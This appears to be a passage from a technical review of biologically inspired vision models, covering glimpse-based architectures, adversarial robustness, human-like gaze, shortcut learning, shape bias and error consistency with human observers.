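Hassler and colleagues reward each glimpse by how much it reduces the error. If a glimpse raises the probability of the correct label from 0.2 to 0.5, the error falls from 1.61 to 0.69 and the reward is 0.92. They also tried crediting a glimpse with later improvements, but the resulting models did worse when they took more glimpses than in training.

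Another option is to skip the training and take the locations from a transformer's attention map. In *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) used DINO, a transformer that learns from unlabelled images. DINO's attention gives each of the 196 patches in an image a score. They revealed a small square of patches around the highest score, blocked that area from being chosen again, and repeated this ten times. With these squares, DINO kept most of its accuracy on the full image. But DINO has to process the whole image to produce the map and then process the chosen squares, so the method takes more computation than a single look. The researchers acknowledge this and also tested maps that need less computation, taken from earlier layers and from shrunken images.

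### From digits to whole scenes

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues set the pattern for models that look in successive glimpses with the Recurrent Attention Model in 2014. For each glimpse, it took several crops of increasing size around a point and shrank them all to the same number of pixels. It then combined successive glimpses into a single list of numbers. For five years such models handled little beyond digits. In a 2015 test on dog breeds, one did only modestly better than an ordinary network and seemed to gain little from any glimpse after the first. Saccader applied the approach to ImageNet in 2019, and GFNet then used it to save computation there.

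Two systems from 2026, FoAViS and the one introduced in *CanViT* (Berreby, Du and colleagues, 2026), replace the single list with a map of the scene. Each glimpse updates the part of the map that matches its place in the image, so the model records where things are as well as what they are. The map also lets the models label every pixel of a scene, which most earlier models could not do. Otherwise the two designs differ considerably.

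| | CanViT | FoAViS |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A crop at any position and zoom, resized to 128 by 128 pixels | 64 by 64 log-polar samples, densest at the fixation point |
| Memory | A grid of tokens that exchanges information with each glimpse through attention | A 64 by 64 grid whose cells each update separately |
| Policy in training | None, glimpses are random | Learned together with the task |
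| ImageNet accuracy | 84.5% | 68.5% after four glimpses |

The accuracy gap is weak evidence about which design is better, because the models were trained so differently. CanViT learned from a billion random glimpses of 13.2 million images to predict the features that DINOv3, the transformer that FOVI adapts, extracts from the full image. FoAViS has a simple convolutional backbone trained from scratch on ImageNet.

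### Does it matter where the model looks?

Berreby and colleagues argue that researchers have focused too much on the policy. With perfect vision and memory, a simple policy and a clever one would be equally accurate after enough glimpses of a still scene, and no policy can make up for a poor observer. CanViT's results partly support this. Without a trained policy, it scored 38.5 after one glimpse and 45.9 after several on ADE20K, a test in which networks label every pixel of a scene. The best earlier glimpse model scored 27.6.

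A real model has a limited number of glimpses, though, and Hassler and colleagues tested how much the choice of locations matters under that limit. They trained one version of FoAViS on random locations and another together with its policy for choosing them, then ran both in several ways. The figures below are for ImageNet with four glimpses.

| Training | Locations in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
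| Random locations | Random | 63.7% |
| Random locations | A fixed triangle | 65.0% |
| Random locations | Those the learned policy chose | 66.3% |
| With the policy | Its own choices | 68.5% |
| Ordinary network | None, a full image of 128 by 128 pixels | 70.5% |

Learning a policy for where to look adds 4.8 points over random locations. About half of that comes from the better locations themselves, since a network trained on random locations gains 2.6 points from them. The rest appears only when the network trains with the policy, perhaps because it then learns from more informative glimpses. This is a reasonable objection to training only on random glimpses, at least for a small model.

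The ordinary network in the last row gets the same number of pixels as the four glimpses together, in a single evenly sampled image, and scores 2 points higher than FoAViS. On ADE20K it is ahead by 6.4 points. Log-polar sampling oversamples the very centre, so some of the glimpses' samples are redundant. FoAViS also updates each cell of its memory separately, which limits how it can combine information across the image. FoAViS does best where the useful detail is small and hidden. On cluttered pictures where the task is to find one digit among letters, random locations gave 90.6%, the learned policy 99.4% and the ordinary network 99.5%.

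### Are glimpse models harder to attack?

Mukherjee and colleagues tested GFNet and FALcon against black-box attacks. FALcon starts from a grid of points, expands a box around each one that seems to contain an object, and sends the most confident box to a classifier. They generated the attacks on a substitute network, ResNet-34, and let each pixel change by up to 8/255. Under PGD, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 31.5% accuracy, FALcon 49.8% and GFNet 57.8%. Under the strongest of the four attacks, the ResNet-50 kept 11.6% and GFNet 41.2%. They describe the glimpse models as two to three times as robust as the ordinary network.

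They attribute this to smaller images and several fixation points. A control experiment partly separates these effects. They made the attacked images at full size, then shrank them before giving them to the ordinary network, which had trained only on full-size images. The GFNet column uses glimpses as wide as the shrunken image, which is 96 pixels in the top row.

| Image the ordinary network receives | Ordinary network, clean | Ordinary network, attacked | GFNet, attacked |
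|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 224 pixels wide | 76.2% | 31.5% | 57.8% |
| Shrunk to 128 pixels | 64.4% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Shrunk to 96 pixels | 52.4% | 46.0% | 57.8% |

Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which removes much of a fine perturbation. At 128 pixels, this brought the ordinary network within 1.4 points of GFNet, even though the small images put the ordinary network at a disadvantage. When the attack came from a ResNet-50 instead, the ordinary network scored 51.4% on the 128-pixel images and GFNet scored 46.0%. The same attack reduces the ordinary network to 0% at full size, but that comparison is unfair because the attack is white-box for the ordinary network and black-box for GFNet.

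GFNet also did better when Mukherjee and colleagues computed attacks directly on 96-pixel images, so that no shrinking could weaken the attacks afterwards. It scored 34.4% and the ordinary network 13.2%, so shrinking doesn't explain all of GFNet's advantage. The advantage at this size could come from the several glimpses or from GFNet's training on 96-pixel images. The experiment didn't include a ResNet-50 trained at that size, which would settle the question. The published GFNet scores are also only for its answers after the fourth glimpse, so they don't show how much the later glimpses add to the first.

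FALcon is weaker evidence that several glimpses help than it seems. Its classifier is a ResNet-50 with no extra training, and the final answer depends on a single box, so its gain probably comes from cropping and resizing. Luo and colleagues found the same effect of cropping in 2015. However, Mukherjee and colleagues show that the perturbation leads to the wrong label from some starting points but not from others, which would help a system that combined the answers from all of them.

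In the journal version, which has the same title, Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2025) report an improvement of 2 to 21% under black-box attacks. They also report 1.5 to 2 times the accuracy of ordinary networks on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Weak attacks can't have inflated that result, because the photographs are unaltered.

### Attacking the whole process

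A black-box attack on a substitute network does not use information about how a glimpse model picks its locations. An attacker with full access could try to change both the location and the content of a glimpse. One of Mukherjee and colleagues' examples suggests that this is possible, because the perturbation made FALcon find an object far from the real one. They leave white-box attacks to future work.

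The hard choice also makes a white-box test difficult to interpret, because it masks the gradient that a standard attack would need to move the fixations. The SPSA attack avoids this problem by repeatedly changing all the pixels at random and using the output's responses to estimate which way to change them. Elsayed and colleagues attacked their hard-attention models with both gradients and SPSA, and concluded that the models were not substantially more robust than ordinary CNNs. This is the closest anyone has come to attacking the full process, and it counts against the idea that glimpses protect a network by themselves. However, the test covered only one family of models, from 2019, and nobody seems to have repeated it on GFNet, CanViT or FoAViS.

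Other designs that select locations have similar gaps. Shah and Raj, for instance, held R-Blur's fixation points constant during their attacks. In the token-selecting transformer of Akkaya and colleagues, the attack's changes seemed to concentrate on the object more than in a standard transformer, but the only evidence is example pictures. If the pattern holds generally, an attack can follow a network's selection even when no gradient passes through that selection.

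### Do the models look where people look?

Some researchers build glimpse models to understand eye movements, and compare a model's scanpath, the order and position of its fixations, with people's scanpaths. Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths*, show that this comparison can easily mislead. They used eye recordings from people viewing 9,116 CIFAR-10 test images, in which the object is usually in the middle, where most fixations fall.

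They tested a "policy" that looked at the exact centre of every image twelve times in a row. It scored 702 on a standard measure of the distance between a model's gaze path and a human's, which allows for differences in timing. A perfect match scores 0, and staring at a corner scores 2,024. The best of their trained glimpse models scored 784, making it less human-like on this measure than the policy that never moved its gaze.

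Pan and colleagues therefore built a corrected score. It rescales four standard measures so that the corner policy gets 0 and a copy of the human path gets 1, subtracts the centre policy's score, and adds up to 0.1 for human-like movement. The most human-like model, which had a small sharp patch with a blurrier surround, scored 0.029 and classified 58.5% of the images correctly. The most accurate model, which had only the sharp patch, scored 0.006 and classified 65.3% correctly.

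A perfect copy of the human path would score about 0.75 on this scale, so the best model is barely above the centre policy. That model did worse than the centre policy on two of the four standard measures, and its gaze travelled 190 pixels per image, compared with 430 for people. The runner-up, a model without a surround, scored 0.026. The main comparison used one training run per setting, so the top two could easily swap places. The correction is well founded, and it makes earlier claims of human-like gaze on centred pictures hard to trust unless the studies included a centre policy for comparison.

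Hassler and colleagues compared FoAViS with human recordings in more detail and found a partial match. Like people, models trained on natural images moved their gaze horizontally and vertically more often than diagonally, and they avoided places they had just sampled, although training did not directly reward this. But the models made longer jumps than people do, and they lacked the human habit of making a long jump to a new area and then exploring it with short ones.

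In *Why We Look Where We Look*, Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked whether human fixations follow from trying to understand a scene with foveated vision. They blurred each image increasingly with distance from the fixation point and had a vision-language model describe it. A small policy network learned to pick four fixations. Its reward was the similarity between the descriptions of the blurred and sharp images, so it learned to look where sharpness changed the description most. It received no human eye recordings.

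To set the blur, the researchers had 20 people describe 277 pictures after two or four fixations. They adjusted the blur until the model, following the same fixations, described the pictures as accurately as the people did. They then compared where the model fixated with where 50 other people did when viewing 147 scenes for two seconds each with no task. Both the model and the viewers fixated mostly on people, text and the objects that people in the scene were holding or looking at. The model matched the human pattern less closely when the researchers retrained it with much weaker or much stronger blur, or when its task was to find the smallest object or name the type of scene.

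This is better evidence than a raw scanpath score, because the test scenes had their most eye-catching regions away from the centre and the comparison included several controls. It shows that the human setting beats two extremes, but not that the match peaks exactly at the human level. The measure also counts the kinds of things the fixations fall on, and a model trained on human eye recordings did better on exact positions.

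### Gaze and recognition errors

Where a network fixates determines which details it receives, but not how it uses them. Two observers can fixate the same point on the image of a cat with an elephant's skin, and one may identify it by shape and the other by texture.

According to Dallain and colleagues, DINO's attention maps resemble human gaze to a significant degree, yet DINO has no fovea, no eye movements and no sequence of looks. A network can therefore produce human-like gaze patterns while processing images very differently from humans. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy and human-like gaze were only modestly related across settings.

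The reward that Murlidaran and colleagues used measures how closely the model's description of the blurred picture matches its description of the sharp one. This limits what the model can show about errors, because if it mistakes a violin for a guitar in the sharp picture, the policy is rewarded for fixations that reproduce the mistake.

Differences between a model's gaze and human gaze can be more informative than similarities. Murlidaran and colleagues' model looked at people's bodies where human viewers looked at their faces, so it got less detail from the region that shows identity and mood. When the researchers added a second task, judging each person's age, gender and emotion, the model looked at people about as often as humans did, but still less often at their faces. They suggest this may be partly because the model processes faces poorly and its blur leaves out crowding.

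To test whether successive glimpses make recognition more human, researchers would have to show the same pictures to people, a glimpse model and an ordinary network. They would then measure error consistency, the extent to which each model fails on the same pictures as people.

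## Do these designs reduce reliance on texture and shortcuts?

A network can classify adversarial or corrupted images accurately and still rely on the wrong features. The most direct test is to add a feature to the training images that predicts the label, then change or remove it in the test images. If accuracy falls sharply, the network was relying on that feature.

### Planted cues

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, added three kinds of cue to CIFAR-10 images, one kind per experiment. One was speckle, which turned between 3% and 6% of the pixels black or white, depending on the category. Another was a shift in the brightness of the whole image by up to 50 of the 255 steps, also depending on the category, with slight random variation from pixel to pixel. The third was a single pixel whose position and colour varied only a little within each category. People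 can hardly see that pixel, and they struggle to tell one category's speckle from another's.

The researchers enlarged the pictures to 224 by 224 pixels and used them to train two CNNs, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, both pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. Both networks were almost perfect when the test pictures carried the right cue. Without any cue, accuracy fell close to the 10% expected from guessing, although ResNet-101 did somewhat better in the single-pixel test. When the test pictures carried another category's speckle or pixel, accuracy was at or below chance because the networks gave the label that went with the cue.

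Training on clean images first did not prevent the network from relying on the pixel. VGG-16 reached nearly 90% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10, and the researchers then continued its training with the pixel present. Accuracy fell to 0% when images contained another category's pixel, and to near chance when they contained no pixel. In a separate test, the researchers added the pixel to only three of the ten categories. The network learned the other seven normally but relied only on the pixel for those three.

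Even when only 90% of the training pictures contained the pixel, accuracy on pictures without it was about 70%, compared with about 90% for a network trained on unaltered pictures. Weight decay, which is supposed to encourage more general solutions, made this worse.

Malhotra and colleagues then replaced VGG-16's first layer with 64 fixed Gabor filters, in eight orientations, four phases and two shapes. Each network used a single stripe spacing, between 3 and 8 pixels, and the images were greyscale and 32 pixels wide. With spacings of at least 4 or 5 pixels, accuracy was about the same whether the speckle or single-pixel cue matched the correct class, matched a wrong class or was missing. The brightness cue still had some effect, though less than in the ordinary networks.

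Gabor filters help because each one sums light over an area. In a typical round filter with stripes 5 pixels apart, the Gaussian envelope has a standard deviation of about 2 pixels, and a matching stripe pattern drives the filter about 14 times as strongly as a single pixel of the same contrast. The pixel's signal still gets through, but it is faint compared with the rest of the image, so the object is presumably easier for later layers to learn from. The brightness cue covers the whole image, and although Gabor filters respond only weakly to a uniform change in brightness, the response is apparently still strong enough to reveal the cue.

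The filters that gave this protection also lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 from about 95% to about 70%. Malhotra and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the missing colour and the single stripe spacing, and the rest to fine detail that ordinary networks exploit and people ignore. On that view, the loss reflects a flaw in ordinary networks more than in the filters. This is only partly convincing, because people do use colour. The researchers also suggest that the form of the filters matters more than their exact settings, which made little difference. But they didn't test a plain blur, which would also weaken a single pixel.

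### What the filters let through

Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge that a network would go back to using a shortcut if the planted feature were large enough to pass through the filters. Many real shortcuts are large enough, such as the grass behind a cow, which is full of the oriented edges that Gabor filters respond to. The experiment excluded colour cues only because its pictures were greyscale. VOneNet and EVNet take in colour, so a reddish tint on every picture of one category would reach their trained layers.

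Texture is harder to filter out than a single planted pixel. VOneNet's finest filters repeat every 5 pixels, the same spacing that blocked the planted pixel in 32-pixel-wide images, so they should weaken a one-pixel cue in much the same way. But VOneNet's images are 224 pixels wide, and at that size the wrinkles on an elephant's skin usually span more than one pixel, so a good deal of texture gets through.

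Some indirect evidence also suggests that fixed filters discourage shortcuts. In *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*, Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021) built fixed filter banks, mainly Gabor filters, into standard networks including ResNet-50. These networks tolerated noise better and gained around 20 to 35% in accuracy on test pictures unlike those in training. On ImageNet, VOneNet's V1 block added only 3.8 points on pictures in other styles. The two results don't conflict, because the pictures and networks differed, but the larger gain may not carry over to full-size photographs.

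### Shape bias with a front-end

Piper and colleagues measured shape bias on the conflict images, which combine one object's shape with another's texture. ResNet-50 scored 18.8%, VOneNet 31.6% and EVNet 48.9%, compared with about 96% for people. VOneNet closes about a sixth of the gap between ResNet-50 and people, and EVNet about two fifths, although neither was trained to favor shape.

A higher shape bias did not always come with better recognition. Removing EVNet's P cells raised its shape bias further but greatly reduced its accuracy and robustness. The remaining coarse greyscale channel carries much less texture information, so the network can classify fewer images by texture without recognizing shapes any better.

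Shape bias can rise without any improvement in shape recognition because it is the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers. Suppose a plain network gives 188 shape answers and 812 texture answers to 1,000 conflict images, for a shape bias of 18.8%. Suppose a new front-end then leaves the shape answers unchanged but turns 616 of the texture answers into labels that match neither shape nor texture, leaving 196. The shape bias rises to 49%, about the same as EVNet's, although the network recognises no more shapes than before.

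Losing texture information probably doesn't fully explain EVNet's improvement. EVNet was also more accurate than ResNet-50 on pictures in other styles, where the usual textures are often missing or altered, and there is no obvious reason why losing texture information alone would help there.

### How good is the conflict test?

The conflict images come from a style-transfer program, which keeps the layout of one picture and gives it the texture statistics of another. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested whether people can recognise these images. They had 88 people classify 100 images each, half by shape and half by texture, using the standard conflict images and a new set called REFINED-BIAS. They measured agreement between people with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The table also gives the average accuracy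 of a range of CNNs choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

| Image set | People's agreement on shape | People's agreement on texture | CNN accuracy on shape | CNN accuracy on texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conflict images | 0.73 | 0.29 | 4% | 21% |
| REFINED-BIAS | 0.98 | 0.80 | 46% | 63% |

If people used 16 labels about equally often, a kappa of 0.29 would mean that two people agreed on only about a third of the images. So part of the 96% human shape bias may come from unclear textures, because people who can't tell what a texture is supposed to be will tend to answer with the shape.

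The shape cue has a problem too. Kim and colleagues found that, across categories, networks' accuracy on the shape cue in conflict images correlated mainly with their accuracy on edges alone and hardly at all with their accuracy on silhouettes. A network can therefore score well on "shape" by matching pieces of contour without taking in the whole outline. Accuracy on the texture cue also correlated with accuracy on the pure shapes, which suggests that the textures contain some shape information.

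Measured shape bias also depends on the scoring. The usual test considers only a short list of permitted labels. Scored this way, the CNNs matched the shape on 20% of the conflict images and the texture on 30%, a shape bias of 40%. When the same networks were scored on the same images over all 1,000 labels, they matched the shape on 4% and the texture on 21%, a shape bias of 16%.

Kim and colleagues propose separate scores for shape and texture. Each score is the average, across images, of 1 divided by the correct label's rank among all 1,000 labels. A network that loses texture information then gets a lower texture score, but its shape score does not automatically rise. However, the image set uses different categories for the two cues, such as clocks and hourglasses for shape and strawberries and brain coral for texture, so a difference between the two scores may partly reflect which objects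 are easier to recognise.

Despite these criticisms, the ranking of ResNet-50, VOneNet and EVNet still roughly holds, because all three were tested on the same images. But the criticisms make a gain of 10 or 30 points much harder to interpret.

### Training on an infant's view of the world

Changing the training pictures has raised shape bias further than any front-end has. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of how human acuity, colour vision and contrast sensitivity (the ability to detect faint patterns) develop from birth to age 25. They trained networks on pictures that start out blurry, nearly colourless and without faint patterns, then improve on the human timetable. In one version, each pass through the data represents two months of life. The network can be an ordinary ResNet-50,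 and all the tests use sharp pictures.

Normal training on 1.5 million Ecoset images gave a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. A version of the visual diet tuned for accuracy reached 70% shape bias and 65.0% accuracy. A balanced version reached 83% shape bias but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and one tuned for shape reached 90%. Shape bias also rose in all eight other CNN and transformer designs tested.

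The 90% is less impressive because Lu and colleagues chose the settings for each version partly by their shape bias on these same conflict images. The gain held up with larger training sets, so it isn't specific to one dataset. But the settings are still partly tuned to a test with the faults described above.

Contrast sensitivity accounted for most of the gain. Training with that component alone gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for acuity alone, 44% for acuity and colour together, and 85% for all three. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap between 73% and 41% is too large for that to matter much. The result is surprising because earlier work of this kind had concentrated on blur.

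Blur removes fine patterns, while limited contrast sensitivity removes faint ones. A dog's outline against a bright wall is a strong pattern, but the variation in its coat is often faint, even where some of it is fairly coarse. A contrast threshold removes that coarse variation, which blur leaves in place. Lu and colleagues found that the strong patterns in a blurred picture mostly preserve the object's overall structure, and that the faint ones mostly carry texture.

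This may help explain the front-ends' higher shape bias. VOneNet's noise masks weak responses more than strong ones, somewhat like a contrast threshold. Comparing the shape bias of VOneNets trained with and without noise would test this idea.

The order of the training pictures also mattered. When the network saw the same mixture of degraded pictures but with the stages of development shuffled, its shape bias was markedly lower after the first 20 simulated months. The gain therefore can't come entirely from more varied training images.

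### Recognising an abstract shape

Lu and colleagues also used IllusionBench, a test that counts correct shape answers directly. In each of its 6,874 pictures, the elements of a scene are arranged to form one of 16 abstract shapes. Shape recall is how often a network names the shape, and scene recall is how often it names the scene.

Shape recall was 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 17.1% for the best vision transformer. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures repainted in other textures reached only 14.3%, although such networks are among the most shape-biased on the conflict images, and it still grouped the test pictures mainly by scene. Training with the visual diet tuned for shape raised shape recall to 36.2% and cut scene recall to 20.1%, from about 60% in other networks.

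The version tuned for accuracy had a shape recall of only 16.4%, even though the same recipe had roughly doubled shape bias on the conflict images. A network can therefore move most of the way to the human score on the standard test and still miss most shapes that depend on the overall arrangement of the parts. Doshi and colleagues found something similar in their contour test on AlexNet, where features learned from photographs were barely enough to detect a curve made of separate patches. The shape bias of VOneNet and EVNet doesn't show whether they are any better at this, and IllusionBench would be a more informative test for them.

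### When the shortcut survives the degradation

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* that how reliably a cue predicts the label early in training is what matters, and that a degraded image can still contain a perfectly reliable cue. They therefore disagree with the idea, which the visual diet seems to imply, that worse images early in training make better networks.

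They laid a texture pattern over each CIFAR-10 picture and varied how often the pattern matched the label. Because there are ten categories, a pattern that matches 10% of the time carries no information about the label, while one that always matches identifies the label. They first trained a simple classifier on each of seven fixed representations, most of them from large pretrained networks. The table gives the average results on pictures where the overlay belongs to the wrong category and on pictures with the overlay removed.

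| Training pictures | Answers that follow the object | Answers that follow the overlay | Accuracy without the overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay matches 10% of the time | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% |
| Overlay matches 75% of the time | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% |
| Overlay always matches | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% |
| Overlay always matches, pictures degraded | 5.6% | 77.3% | 12.9% |

Degrading the images made the problem worse because it damaged the object as well as the overlay, and the overlay remained easier to use.

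The result is compatible with the visual diet if the two kinds of degradation affected the cue differently. In ordinary photographs, texture is an imperfect guide to the label and much of it is faint, so a contrast threshold makes it less useful than the outline. Park and colleagues added a strong artificial pattern that predicted the label perfectly and remained after the degradation. Similarly, the Gabor filters blocked the planted-pixel shortcut because they made the pixel harder to use than the object, and they would not help against an overlay that passed through them.

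Park and colleagues also trained whole networks from the start. Those that began with an uninformative overlay followed the object on 30.5% of the conflicting pictures and the overlay on 6.8%. After one pass through data in which the overlay always matched, they followed the object on 4.7% and the overlay on 82.7%. After 48 passes, every network followed the overlay every time. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers found much the same when they added the pixel late in training.

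Protection that comes only from early training can disappear when someone retrains the network on new data, as is common. A fixed front-end has an advantage because retraining the later layers doesn't change its filters, but this helps only with the cues those filters remove.

### Is the architecture to blame?

Researchers disagree about whether CNNs rely on texture because of their architecture or their training images. According to *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022), Hermann and colleagues showed in 2020 that CNNs can learn to classify by overall shape from training images altered in naturalistic ways. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the differences between people and CNNs may come mainly from the data. The visual diet result supports this conclusion, since the diet raised the shape bias of an unchanged ResNet-50 from 34% to as much as 90%.

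*CNNs Don’t See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the architecture of convolutional networks causes their texture bias. Convolutional filters cover small areas, so they pick up local patterns, and pooling then discards the exact spatial relations that make up a shape. On this view, training on altered pictures changes a network's answers but not how it works, and the texture bias returns when the data change.

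Kayyam's main evidence is a small experiment with striped squares and dotted circles, in which either shape or texture was enough to learn the task. The networks did almost perfectly when the two agreed, and followed the texture when he swapped the pairing. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. A vision transformer and a plain network with no convolution behaved the same way. Since a network without small filters or pooling also follows the texture, the data or the training method must contribute, perhaps because a repeating pattern provides the same evidence in many places. A small transformer that Park and colleagues trained on shapes with matching textures also followed the texture 94% of the time when the two conflicted.

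Kayyam also tested a CNN in which only a few units could be active at once. It relied more on shape in the squares and circles but showed no improvement on textured versions of two other simple datasets. He presents this as proof that a network's structure can shift the balance between texture and shape, and recommends networks with feedback or with explicit representations of how parts fit together. His prediction that the bias returns on new data is better supported than his explanation for it, because the *Feature blindness* experiments found that it does return.

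### People ignore cues they can see

In those experiments, people and CNNs learned to sort artificial figures into five categories. Each figure was made of coloured patches grouped into segments that together formed an overall shape. Both the shape and one other feature predicted the category. Depending on the version of the experiment, the other feature was the position of a particular coloured patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches or the colour of the whole figure. The test then separated the two features. Each version had 25 human participants.

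When shape and a second feature were both perfectly reliable, people used shape and performed at chance on patch position, segment colour and patch size. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet mostly used the second feature. Malhotra and colleagues then made shape reliable in only 80% of the training figures and kept the second feature at 100%. People still used shape, while the network relied almost entirely on the second feature. The exception for people was the colour of the whole figure, which about half of them used when it was as reliable as shape and 18 of 25 used when it was more reliable.

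A ResNet-50 that started with a shape bias, from training on repainted ImageNet pictures, did no better in the same test. With 49 of its 50 layers frozen, so that only the final classifier could learn, it still switched to the more reliable feature. The frozen layers evidently carried both kinds of information, and the classifier used whichever predicted the label best.

People also failed to learn some non-shape features when each was the only feature available. They learned the colour of the whole figure (98.7% correct) and to some extent the patch size (52.4%), but stayed close to the 20% expected from guessing on the segment colour and the patch position, while the CNN learned all four. In a further test with 10 people per group, Malhotra and colleagues told participants which feature to look for, tripled the viewing time to three seconds and offered a larger bonus. Accuracy on the segment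 colour and the patch position was still at chance.

The researchers suspect that working memory limits people here, because they would have to keep track of several colours or positions and the category that goes with each. The participants were also adults with a lifetime of experience in which shape was a good guide to what things are, so the experiment can't separate the effects of habit from those of built-in limits.

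Either way, early vision doesn't explain why people ignore the patches, because the patches were clearly visible. A simulated retina or V1 can remove only what the eye and the first stage of the cortex would lose, so it would pass these patches on to the trained layers. To ignore them as people do, a network would need some limit on what its later stages can learn.

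## Do these networks make the same mistakes as people?

A network can match a person's accuracy and still fail on different pictures. If each recognises 80% of a set of distorted photographs, the person might miss the ones where fog hides the outline, while the network misses the ones where noise disturbs the texture. That would suggest they rely on different features. To find out whether a network has become more like human vision, researchers therefore compare answers image by image. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) traces this approach to a 1963 proposal called molecular psychophysics, which compares behaviour trial by trial instead of through averages.

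### Measuring shared mistakes

The usual measure, error consistency, starts from the share of images on which two observers agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. Some of that agreement is chance. If two observers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the images and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), compares the agreement beyond chance with the most there could be:

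κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two observers agree on 74% of the images, κ = (0.74 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.19. In a set of 1,000 images, each observer misses 200. They would share 40 of those misses if their errors were unrelated, and they share 70 when κ is 0.19. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, and a negative κ means that they share fewer errors than expected by chance. κ does not depend on which wrong answer each observer gives, so a network that calls a blurred dog a truck still shares an error with a person who calls it a cat.

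Differences in accuracy limit how high κ can be. A network that is 95% correct and a person who is 72% correct must disagree on at least 23% of the images, which caps κ at 0.24 even if the person also makes all of the network's errors. The cap falls to zero as the network approaches perfect accuracy. Estimates of κ are also noisy. In the 74% example, a test with 160 images would give a 95% interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.40, and 1,000 images would narrow it to about 0.10 to 0.27. Small differences in κ between two networks are therefore unreliable without a large test set.

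### Error consistency with a V1 front-end

Most of the scores below come from a benchmark that Robert Geirhos and colleagues released in 2021 with *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. It has 17 sets of altered pictures, including noisy and rotated photographs, silhouettes and sketches. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and chose one of 16 categories. On average, they were right 72% of the time and the κ between two people was 0.43.

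Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023), in *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, ran this benchmark on several versions of AlexNet, including one with VOneNet's front-end and another, LCL-V2Net, with a front-end modelled on V2.

| Version of AlexNet | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on altered pictures | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
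| Ordinary training | 0.165 | 44.3% | 59.0% |
| VOneNet front-end | 0.168 | 40.7% | 49.1% |
| Adversarial training | 0.176 | 39.1% | 39.9% |
| V2 front-end | 0.211 | 49.2% | 52.7% |

The simulated V1 made AlexNet's errors hardly more human, raising κ by only 0.003, about 1% of the gap between the ordinary AlexNet's score and a second person's. The network with the simulated V1 also made more errors than the ordinary AlexNet. Parthasarathy and colleagues could not retrain VOneNet effectively, so they used the published network, which lacks batch normalisation, a step that rescales the responses inside a network during training. The ordinary AlexNet also lacked it, so the comparison between the two networks is reasonably fair.

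The V2 front-end closed about 17% of the distance. It consists of AlexNet's first two layers, whose filters were learned from unlabelled photographs rather than set by hand as in VOneNet's block. Each layer was trained with its own objective, which was to respond the same way to two slightly shifted and rescaled versions of a patch of a photograph while keeping its different features uncorrelated. The patches are 48 pixels wide for the first layer and 96 for the second, with larger shifts, because receptive fields roughly double in size from V1 to V2. Parthasarathy and colleagues then froze both layers and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet labels.

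This front-end explained 41.7% of the variance in recordings from 103 macaque V2 cells, compared with 35.3% for the ordinary AlexNet and 39.7% for the adversarially trained one. VOneNet still did better on V1 cells. In this small group of networks, then, human-like errors went with a match to V2 but not to V1. That is suggestive, but the V2 network also differs in other ways. Its later layers use batch normalisation, and its first two layers blur their responses before shrinking them, which itself affects how human-like a network is.

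The behavioural evidence for the other designs is less direct. Piper and colleagues measured EVNet's shape bias, Harrington and colleagues measured how far from the point of gaze object detectors perform as well as people, and studies of glimpse models have compared gaze paths. None of these measures shows whether a network and a person make mistakes on the same images.

### Larger networks and a plain blur

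Enlarging the network and its training set has been the most reliable way to make its errors more like people's. Parthasarathy and colleagues, summarising the 2021 benchmark and later work, report that both changes significantly improve predictions of people's answers on individual images. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.28 on the same benchmark for OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a transformer trained on about two billion captioned images. That is well above the score of any of the AlexNets.

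The table gives their main comparison. ViT-22B is a transformer with 22 billion weights, and Imagen is an image generator that researchers adapted to classify pictures.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
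| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Scale evidently doesn't raise κ without limit, since ViT-22B scores slightly below OpenCLIP. Both are more accurate than people on these pictures, and Wolff and colleagues found that OpenCLIP models tend to reach their highest κ when they are as accurate as people. To improve further, a network has to get some pictures right that people get wrong, presumably by using features that people don't use.

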